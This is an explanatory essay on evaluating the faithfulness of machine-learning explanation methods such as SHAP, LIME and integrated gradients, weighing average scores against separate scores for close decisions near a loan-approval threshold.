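# Should explanation faithfulness be measured on close decisions or on average?

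## What faithfulness scores measure and what makes a decision close

Many machine-learning models are too complicated for people to see why they gave a particular output. Developers therefore pair them with explanation methods, software that names the parts of the input behind an output, such as the facts about a loan applicant that pushed a model towards refusal. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually relied on. Researchers usually score faithfulness on every input in a test set and publish the average. Whether the average is the right number to publish is disputed, because some of the decisions it covers are close, meaning the model nearly made them the other way.

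A lender might use a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and decline anyone who scores above 0.30. An applicant who scores 0.31 and another who scores 0.85 are both refused and given reasons, perhaps high debts and a short credit history. A slightly better application would have got the first applicant the loan, but the second would still have been refused. An average faithfulness score over all applicants does not show whether the stated reasons were equally accurate for these two. Should an auditor measure the reasons given to applicants just above the cutoff separately, use one figure for everybody, or focus on the refusals that do the most damage if they are wrong?

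In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit must by law send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule calls for reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use these notices as their test case, with a model that denies a loan when the predicted default probability exceeds a threshold. The duty to give accurate reasons remains in force, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and a 2026 rule dropped a separate anti-discrimination test from the same regulation.

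### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it in relation to the model's "true reasoning process", which is harder to observe than behaviour. Most tests examine behaviour by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

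Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. "Short credit history" would satisfy most loan officers as a reason for refusal, even if the model had relied on the applicant's postcode. To show that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do well with it because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore exclude human ratings from faithfulness tests altogether. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

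Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or alters the input very slightly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) defines it similarly, as reproducibility under small changes to the input or the model. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Software that printed "short credit history" under every refusal would be perfectly stable but wrong for many applicants. And where a model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar applicants, a faithful explanation has to change too. Stability and faithfulness are easy to confuse, partly because papers use the terms inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that what one paper calls robustness another may call stability or fidelity, and fidelity is elsewhere a synonym for faithfulness.

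Some researchers treat instability as evidence of unfaithfulness. According to Jacovi and Goldberg's reconstruction, these researchers assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations of those decisions should also be similar. Under this assumption, a single pair of conflicting explanations for such decisions counts against a method. Finding no conflict is much weaker evidence in its favor, because proving faithfulness would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

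Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) score faithfulness and stability separately in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods. For faithfulness, they change the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. For stability, they change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. A method can score well on only one of the two. LIME, explained in the next part, was among the most faithful methods they tested, but on simple logistic regression models its stability scores fell in the same range as those of random explanations.

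### How SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME produce attributions

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. A feature can be a word, a patch of an image or an entry on a loan form.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from a base value, the output expected before anything is known about the applicant. The applicant's features are then added one at a time, and each feature's score is the change in output when it is added. That change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The scores sum to the difference between the actual output and the base value. With a base value of 0.12, the scores of the applicant at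 0.31 sum to 0.19. An exact calculation needs a value for every subset of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which software has to approximate unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

Integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It works on models that have gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and the method adds up the gradients along a straight line from there to the real input x. With F as the model's output, and α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the score of feature i is

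(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

These scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting random words if the input is text, and collects the model's output on each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the input and limiting the number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, and they describe the original model only near that input. Because the copies are random, a second run can return different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) is about the uncertainty that enters LIME explanations during this fitting.

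All of these scores depend on choices the user may never see. Sarpong and Commey give an example with two features, both equal to 1, and a model that multiplies them. If the baseline for both features is 0, integrated gradients gives each a score of 1/2, as does the game-theoretic calculation behind SHAP. If the first feature's baseline is 1 instead, integrated gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Each answer is correct for its own baseline. The scores alone don't show which attribution is more faithful, so a tester has to change the model's input to find out.

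### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two of the most common tests of this sort appeared in the ERASER benchmark, a collection of seven language datasets from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. Let r be the set of features that the explanation names, and let p be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full input x. The class stays fixed even if the altered text would get a different prediction. Then:

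comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r only)

If the model relied on r, removing r should lower its confidence in its prediction, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only r should lower that confidence very little, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name.

Suppose a model classifies the film review "The plot was dull and the acting wooden" as negative with probability 0.92. One explanation highlights "dull" and "wooden". Removing those words lowers the probability to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. Keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Another explanation highlights "plot" and "acting". Removing them lowers the probability to 0.90, and keeping only them lowers it to 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.42. The first explanation is more faithful on both measures.

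Neither removal changed the predicted class, because the probability of "negative" stayed above one half. If it had dropped to 0.45, the removal would have caused a decision flip, which some researchers count instead of measuring the fall in probability. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after losing words. Comprehensiveness can never exceed the starting probability, so it depends partly on the model's initial confidence.

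The two measures can also conflict. If a review calls a film dull, tedious and lifeless, an explanation that names only "dull" may score well on sufficiency, because that word alone is enough for a negative verdict. It will score badly on comprehensiveness, because the other two words still support the verdict after "dull" is removed. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to how each measure interprets an explanation. Comprehensiveness treats it as a claim that the output depends on the named features, while sufficiency treats it as a claim that those features are enough to support the output.

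A benchmark averages these single-input scores into one figure. Attribution methods score every word instead of naming a set, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the falls. They report one comprehensiveness and one sufficiency figure per method for each dataset. For a classifier of film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330. Agarwal and colleagues do much the same for tabular data, including several credit datasets, and average over the first 1,000 test cases. On one of the credit datasets, disturbing the features that LIME ranked highest moved a logistic regression model's output by 0.076 on average, compared with 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. A mean comprehensiveness of 0.21 could come from two inputs that both score 0.21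 or from one at 0.37 and one at 0.05.

### Confidence, threshold and margin

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. The operating threshold is the score at which the decision changes. Whoever deploys the model chooses this threshold, and it need not be 0.5. For example, a lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will refuse people who would probably have repaid.

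A close decision is one with a small margin. The margin is either the distance between the score and the operating threshold or, also commonly, the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two classes. The two definitions pick out the same inputs when there are two classes and the threshold is 0.5. At any other threshold they can pick out different inputs, as they do for the lender's applicants and for a bank that blocks a card payment only when its model's fraud probability is above 0.90.

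| Case | Score | Threshold | Confidence | Distance to threshold | Gap between top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant just over the line | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Loan applicant in the middle | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Loan applicant far over the line | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Card payment | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The model assigns a very high probability to the card payment being fraudulent, yet the decision to block it is as close as the refusal of the first applicant. For the applicant in the middle, the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to default and repayment, but the refusal is not close at all.

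In the first row, it is easy to compute comprehensiveness for the wrong class. The model gives that applicant a 0.69 probability of repayment, but the lender still refuses the loan. A score based on the likelier class would test an explanation of why the applicant looked safe, when the applicant wants to know why the loan was refused. Shanklin and colleagues avoid this by tracking a score that rises with the probability of default, so a higher value always supports denial.

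### Epistemic uncertainty

A model can be unsure for two different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at 50%, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while no further information would settle the coin toss. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which for a model usually means a lack of data. They quote the example of a weather forecaster who can be "very certain that the chance of rain is 50%".

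To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers often train the model several times and measure how much the models disagree on an input. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) sets out one standard calculation. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. The epistemic part is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

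Suppose ten retrained loan models all give an applicant a default probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each model's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference between them, is zero. For another applicant, five models give 0.1 and five give 0.9. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. A lender that applied a threshold of 0.5 to the average prediction would place both applicants exactly at the threshold. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast between models that all give the classes equal probability and models that confidently predict different classes.

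A wide margin doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty either. The applicant at 0.85 might have an unusual employment record, and retrained models might put the probability of default anywhere from 0.40 to 0.95. All of those scores are above 0.30, so the applicant would still be refused even though the models disagree widely about the risk.

Papers define epistemic uncertainty differently, as *Position* (2026) points out, and disagreement between retrained models is only an estimate of it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) explains mathematically how this estimate can go wrong. When the training data do not determine a network's prediction, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting values. The developer chooses the spread of these values, and the resulting estimate can be far too high or far too low.

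## The case for averaging over all inputs

The usual practice of publishing one average has a good argument behind it: the average estimates a definite and useful quantity. Let φ(x) be the faithfulness score of the explanation for input x, such as its comprehensiveness, and let μ be the distribution of inputs that the model receives in use. The average score over a random sample from μ estimates

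E[φ(X)], with X a random input from μ

Averaging over all inputs estimates how faithful the next explanation will be, before anyone knows which input it will explain. An auditor can calculate this average from a sample without deciding which decisions count as close, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

### Faithfulness over a population

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, built a theory on this idea. One of their two measures is consistency: inputs that get the same explanation should also get the same prediction. For a single input x, with f as the model,

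consistency(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x)

where x′ is a random input from μ with the same explanation as x. Suppose a lender's software names one main factor for every applicant, approved or refused, and the model refuses 80% of those for whom it names "short credit history". The explanation scores 0.8 for each refused applicant in that group and 0.2 for each approved one. Global consistency is the expected value of these scores over μ.

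Dasgupta and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, extends the comparison to everyone the explanation applies to. Here that means every applicant with a short credit history, including those for whom the software gave a different reason. This is not the ERASER measure of the same name.

Consistency is a weak test on its own. Software that printed "short credit history" on every refusal and "steady income" on every approval would score a perfect 1, whatever the model had relied on. The wider measure would give it a lower score if the model had approved many people with short histories. It is often unclear which other inputs a SHAP or LIME attribution applies to, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only consistency for those methods. SHAP passes automatically because inputs with identical SHAP scores have the same total and so the same output.

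To estimate either measure from n sampled inputs, let Nᵢ be the number of inputs in the sample, counting i itself, that match input i's explanation, and let Aᵢ be the number of those that also share its prediction. The estimate is the average of

(Aᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

with a score of 0 for any input that has no match. If ten sampled applicants share an explanation and the model refuses eight of them, each refused applicant scores 7/9 and each approved one 1/9. The expected squared error of the estimate is at most

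4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share that match it. The first term limits the random error. The second is a bias from explanations that turn up once or never in the sample. With 20 equally common reasons and 1,000 applicants, the bias is practically zero and the first term is 0.004, which means a typical error of at most about 0.06. A guarantee that holds however unevenly the reasons are spread is much more demanding. For an expected squared error of at most ε, it requires a sample of (number of possible explanations) × (12/ε) × log(3/ε), or about 137,000 applicants for 20 reasons and ε = 0.01.

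Scoring one applicant's explanation is harder than these figures suggest. An auditor needs about 150 applicants with the same explanation to get within 0.1 of its true consistency nine times out of ten, according to the inequality that Dasgupta and colleagues use. If the software gives that explanation to one applicant in 1,000, the auditor has to go through about 150,000 applicants. Estimating the average takes far fewer inputs than reliably scoring each rare explanation, because the average pools information from all the explanations.

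If every input gets a unique explanation, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with a true score of 1 from one with a true score of 0.5. In practice, SHAP gives nearly every input a unique explanation. On a census dataset, its estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the attributions to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95. Comprehensiveness avoids this problem because it tests each explanation by altering the input it explains, so it doesn't need other inputs with the same explanation.

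### Choosing a method and comparing papers

A developer normally installs one explanation method for all users. If a loss of faithfulness matters equally wherever it occurs, the best choice is the method with the highest expected faithfulness. (The next section gives a case where it does not matter equally and the average picks the wrong method.) Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, average with this kind of choice in mind. They count decision flips as they remove increasing numbers of the highest-ranked words, then average over the number of words removed and over all inputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) likewise ranks four methods within one combination of dataset, model and data split, because a developer chooses between them within such a combination.

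Averages also make papers comparable. DeYoung and colleagues created ERASER because researchers were using different datasets and metrics, which made progress hard to track. A score for close decisions would bring back some of that difficulty. Margins depend on the model, so two papers that use the same test set but different models would score different inputs. The group of close decisions could also be very small. ERASER's film-review test set has 200 reviews, so the closest tenth would be 20.

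Measuring faithfulness on only some inputs also allows cherry-picking, because a researcher who looks at the results first can search for a group of inputs on which a favoured method wins. If two methods are equally good and the researcher compares them on ten separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one spurious difference is about 40%.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how much freedom researchers already have in choosing how to measure faithfulness. They compared three attribution methods for images under 18 combinations of commonly used settings, such as how many pixels to remove at once and what to replace them with. On a dataset of handwritten digits, replacing pixels with blur instead of random noise moved one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, from last place to first. On chest X-rays,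 they could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing the settings. They had less room to do this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

These results support averaging less strongly than they first appear to. Wickstrøm and colleagues manipulated scores for whole test samples of 100 to 1,000 images, so reporting a single overall figure didn't prevent manipulation. Strata would add more choices, including the definition of margin and the cutoff for "close", but researchers can fix those in advance, as they can the other settings. As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every accepted setting and averaging the ranks. They also warn that averaging across datasets can hide results on individual datasets, and they want the separate rankings published too.

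### How far to trust the score of one input

An average over all inputs is more precise than one over close decisions because it uses more cases. If comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.3 across applicants, the mean over 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.01. The mean over the 40 closest has a standard error of about 0.05, too large to reveal a difference of 0.03 between two methods. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of whether language models' wording matched their internal confidence, which is a different question from whether their stated reasons are faithful. Many of the usual fixed-width confidence bins were empty or nearly so, which made the estimates unstable, so the researchers switched to bins with equal numbers of answers.

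Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) provide the best-known evidence on single inputs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied four attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, to all 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added edge detection, which marks outlines in a picture and ignores the model. They scored every explanation with three metrics. Two measure how the model's confidence changes as pixels are removed, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. The third is the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel.

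They used Krippendorff's α to test whether the metrics ranked the methods in the same order on every image. It is 1 if the ranking never changes from image to image and 0 if the ranking is random. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, with edge detection included, which made the rankings look more consistent. Without edge detection, the values were as follows, with 100 pixels removed for the first two metrics.

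| Metric | α, pixels replaced by the dataset average | α, pixels replaced by random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels removed first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant pixels removed first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with the effect of each pixel | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The averages, by contrast, were precise. Their confidence intervals were barely visible on the graphs, although scores varied widely between images. A defender of averaging can conclude from this variation that nobody should read much into one image's score, but it also makes the average a poor guide to any one image. Suppose one method beats another on 55% of images. A sample of 10,000 would leave little doubt about which method wins more often, but a user who chose that method would still have the worse explanation 45% of the time. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that overall scores do not reliably indicate how methods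 will compare on future images. They also noted that people who make decisions from individual outputs usually care about the individual explanation.

How damaging this is depends on why the scores vary. Averaging removes measurement error without losing anything, but it also hides real differences in explanation quality between images. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) draws a similar distinction in tests of language models, between variation due to the choice of questions and variation in a model's answers to the same question. Tomsett and colleagues could not separate real differences from measurement error. They used deterministic methods on a fixed model, so rerunning them wouldn't have changed the explanations. But the scores could still have varied for reasons other than explanation quality, because removing pixels creates unnatural images on which the model may behave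 oddly.

Some methods do add random error of their own. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reran two of them on unchanged inputs and measured how much the attribution for a person's age changed. The typical change was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP by sampling, and 0.00226 for LIME. This test measured stability and didn't establish which attributions were faithful. But because attributions vary between runs, a faithfulness score from a single run includes some random error, which an auditor can reduce by repeating the run on the same input.

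A larger sample can't correct a flaw in the metric itself. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, replacing removed pixels with average rather than random colours changed which method ranked first, and removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also shows that rankings depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. In *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, two faithfulness metrics were uncorrelated with the others. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

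### Which inputs the average represents

An average faithfulness score depends on which inputs are included. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split a census dataset into two populations, giving people with low recorded incomes a 75% chance of being placed in the first and people with high recorded incomes a 25% chance. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a simple rule, had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934), while SHAP had the highest in the second (0.885). The researchers advise against deploying any explanation method without testing it on the population that will use it.

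Differences between datasets can be larger still. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME on sets of models that perform about equally well, using a faithfulness measure that gives random attributions roughly 0. SHAP averaged 0.626 on house prices and 0.290 on wine quality, while LIME averaged 0.711 and 0.313. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues extended the work of Tomsett and colleagues to 14 methods and eight datasets, and found that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another. Benchmarks may also leave out inputs that matter in use. Gevaert and colleagues scored only images that the model had classified correctly, so their averages do not measure how faithful explanations of mistakes are.

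The inputs whose explanations people use may not be the whole test set either. If a lender sends reasons only to people it refuses, the relevant μ covers only refusals. If staff read explanations only when an applicant appeals, it covers only appeals, which may include many close decisions. If the reason for averaging is to estimate expected faithfulness in use, the average has to be taken over a different set of inputs in each case.

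Even when taken over the right population, an average doesn't show how much faithfulness varies between inputs. If 4% of applicants are close decisions, the mean comprehensiveness of their explanations could fall from 0.20 to zero and the overall mean would drop by only 0.008, less than the standard error for a sample of 1,000 in the earlier example. Pooled figures can also hide differences between correct and wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested automatic measures for detecting unfaithful written reasoning by language models, and found that three worked moderately well on correct answers but none did detectably better than chance on wrong ones.

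Tomsett and colleagues found a similar split by confidence. Their model gave 59% of the test images a confidence above 0.99, so these images dominated every average. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, SHAP and one other method scored worse than a random ordering over the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

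## The case for measuring close decisions separately

The idea of scoring faithfulness separately for different inputs goes back at least to Jacovi and Goldberg, who were addressing a different problem. Papers kept showing that explanation methods were unfaithful, usually by finding cases where they failed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model's reasoning, so anyone who searches long enough will find an input where the loss matters. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for graded measures that would help users judge when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

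Jacovi and Goldberg suggested grading faithfulness by model and task, or "across input space", which means scoring "neighborhoods of similar inputs, or singular inputs themselves". Users could then rely on a method for the inputs where it is known to work, even if it fails elsewhere. They didn't mention margins, and a group of close decisions is not a neighbourhood of similar inputs. A student with no credit history and a retired person with an old bankruptcy could both score 0.31 and have little else in common. Their proposal supports scoring some inputs separately, but dividing inputs by margin needs a separate argument.

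### Who has scored faithfulness by group

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect faithfulness to vary across inputs: attribution scores usually cannot match the size of a classifier's responses everywhere, because its output changes faster in some regions than in others. This is true even if the output only ever rises as a feature rises.

Most studies that divide up the inputs have used demographic groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how closely simple explanation models imitated the predictions of the models they explained. Their data covered incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For disadvantaged groups, this fidelity was up to 21% lower than the average over everyone. Training the explanation models to treat the groups more equally could narrow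 the gaps but did not eliminate them. Their main measure would work just as well with margin strata in place of demographic groups:

largest gap = maximum over groups of (average fidelity over all inputs − average fidelity in the group)

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same measure. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes averaging several metrics within each group and testing whether the averages differ. Stability is one of those metrics, but a gap in stability would not show that either group received unfaithful explanations.

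Other researchers assess the faithfulness of single explanations. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that users deal with individual explanations, not aggregate statistics. They had experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from language models as faithful or unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to these labels because they want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests.

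*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test by margin. The researchers asked people and five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, how much of an object must be red before they would call it red. They then showed both groups line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in, and checked whether the answers followed the stated rule. The distance between the coloured share and the stated threshold is a kind of margin.

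People's stated thresholds averaged 60% if asked before seeing the drawings and 52% if asked afterwards. They followed their own rules least often, about 30% of the time, when the drawing was about half coloured. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating how much of a drawing is coloured. An average over all the drawings would have hidden how concentrated these failures were. But a test restricted to close cases would have missed some of the models' worst failures. Four of the five models named a colour for 15–25% of familiar objects when the drawing contained no colour.

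### How a better average can hide worse explanations

Suppose a test set has 900 easy decisions, with wide margins, and 100 close ones. A developer is choosing between two explanation methods.

| Method | Faithfulness on 900 easy decisions | Faithfulness on 100 close decisions | Average over all 1,000 | Average with equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.55 |
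| B | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.766 | 0.47 |

Method B has the higher overall average, although its score on close decisions is only a third of A's. B scores 0.04 higher than A on each of the 900 other inputs, or 36 in total, and 0.20 lower on each of the 100 close decisions, or 20 in total. A would have the higher average only if close decisions made up more than a sixth of the test set.

B is still the right choice if a loss of faithfulness matters equally on every decision. A is better if a loss on a close decision matters more than 1.8 times (36/20) as much as the same loss on an easy one. So the case against the average depends on whether close decisions deserve that much extra weight.

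The previous section's objection that small groups give noisy estimates matters less here. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group and the two methods' errors are independent, the difference of 0.20 on close decisions has a standard error of about 0.04. The larger overall sample reduces the standard error to about 0.013, but the overall difference is only 0.016, so it could easily be chance. With only 20 close decisions, the standard error would be about 0.09, and the difference of 0.20 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

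A developer who wants one number could weight the two groups equally, which puts A ahead. Gani and colleagues do something similar when they test whether language models' wording matches the models' confidence. They average within confidence bins and weight the bins by width, so a model can't get a better score just because its confidence values cluster in one place. But equal weighting is also a choice, and publishing the two scores separately lets readers apply their own weights.

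A single correlation computed over all questions can mislead more than an average of per-question scores. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question affected a language model's answer with how much the model's explanation implied it did, and for this reason it scores each question separately and averages the scores. Suppose two concepts have effects of 0.1 and 0.2 in one question, and two others have effects of 0.8 and 0.9 in another. If the explanations imply 0.2 and 0.1 for the first question and 0.9 and 0.8 for the second, both put their concepts in the wrong order. The correlation over all four concepts is still 0.96, because both the real and the implied effects are larger in the second question. Mixing close and easy questions could produce this error if concepts generally have larger effects on the close ones.

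### How many decisions are close

In many test sets, close decisions are too rare to affect the average much. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, the model's confidence was 0.8 or less on only 16% of the images, and most of those may not have been close either. If the top class has probability 0.8, the runner-up has at most 0.2, so the gap is at least 0.6. The gap can be below 0.2 only if the confidence is below 0.6.

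Text classifiers show a similar pattern. *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool* (2021) measures confidence as the larger of two class scores minus 0.5, so it ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for certainty. The models predicted with very high confidence in all of its histograms, with one slight exception that peaked just below 0.5.

A deployed system can receive inputs unlike those it was tested on. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification and Unknown Data Detection* (2022) tested an internet traffic classifier on types of traffic it had been trained on and on unknown types. The classifier gave most of the known traffic high probabilities, while those for most of the unknown traffic were spread evenly over the lower range. A test set that contains only familiar inputs may therefore have fewer low-confidence decisions than the system will make in use.

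How many decisions are close depends on where the operating threshold falls, so a shortage of inputs near 0.5 doesn't prove that close decisions are rare. The same classifier treats traffic as unknown when its confidence is below 0.97, a threshold its developers chose. An input with a confidence of 0.98 is therefore only 0.01 away from a different outcome, and known traffic is most common in that part of the scale.

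A language model's final answer may not show that a decision was close. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on mixtures of data reflecting the values of different groups. After ordinary fine-tuning, models that answered directly had a confidence of nearly 1 when the data came from one side, and below 0.25 when the mixture was balanced. When the models reasoned before answering, their confidence stayed near 1 regardless of the mixture. An auditor who looked only at the final answer's probability would therefore find almost no close decisions among the reasoned answers.

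### Why an explanation is worth more near the threshold

The argument for giving close decisions extra weight comes from decision theory. Suppose a loan officer reviews the model's output and thinks the applicant will default with probability p. Refusing someone who would have repaid, a false alarm, costs c₁. Lending to someone who defaults, a miss, costs c₂. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are

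refuse: (1 − p)c₁

lend: pc₂

The best choice is the one with the lower expected cost, the rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for classifiers. The officer should therefore refuse when p is above

t = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

*Empirical Thresholding*, a set of teaching slides from SLDS LMU, gives a credit example in which a bad loan costs three times as much as a wrongful refusal, so the theoretical threshold for the probability of default is 1/4. The slides also show that the cutoff with the lowest measured cost can be far from the theoretical one. An auditor should measure margins from the threshold in actual use, even if it differs from the theoretical one.

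Now suppose that reading an explanation moves the officer's probability up by d or down by d, with equal chance. If both new probabilities are on the same side of t, the decision stays the same and the explanation saves nothing. If they are on opposite sides, one of the two results changes the decision. For an applicant slightly above the threshold, the expected costs are

without the explanation: (1 − p)c₁

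with the explanation: ½(1 − p − d)c₁ + ½(p − d)c₂

The difference between these costs is the value of the explanation. The same calculation works just below the threshold, so in general

value = (c₁ + c₂)(d − |p − t|) / 2 if |p − t| is less than d, and zero otherwise

If c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4 and d = 0.1, then t = 0.2. At p = 0.25, the officer would refuse without an explanation, at an expected cost of 0.75. The explanation moves p either to 0.35, where refusing costs 0.65, or to 0.15, where lending costs 0.60. The average cost is 0.625, so the explanation is worth 0.125. At p = 0.5, the officer refuses whether p moves to 0.4 or to 0.6, so the explanation is worth nothing. The explanation is worth the most, 0.25, when p = t.

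The same principle holds beyond this example. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information has value only if it might make a currently best action no longer the best. It is most valuable to someone undecided between actions. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* likewise finds that, for any utility function under fairly general conditions, information is most valuable when a person is indifferent between options, and less valuable the more strongly they prefer one. If the officer can also refer an application to a senior colleague, there may be two thresholds, and decisions near either one are close.

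Reading explanations takes time, which narrows the useful range further. If the time spent reading one is equivalent to a loss of 0.05, reading it is worthwhile only when p is within 0.08 of the threshold (between 0.12 and 0.28). Doctors face a similar choice about tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease between which a doctor should order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower one and treat without testing if it is above the higher one.

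### What faithfulness adds to that value

The formula gives the value of an explanation that moves the officer's probability in the right direction. An unfaithful explanation might be just as persuasive but carry no information. At p = 0.25, it would still lead the officer to lend half the time, but the real probability of default would remain 0.25, so lending would cost 1.00. The average cost would be 0.875, compared with 0.75 for no explanation and 0.625 for an informative one.

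The difference between the informative and the misleading explanation is 0.25. It is the same for every applicant within d of the threshold, because the harm from the misleading one grows with distance as fast as the benefit of the informative one shrinks:

(c₁ + c₂)(d − |p − t|)/2 + (c₁ + c₂)|p − t|/2 = (c₁ + c₂)d/2

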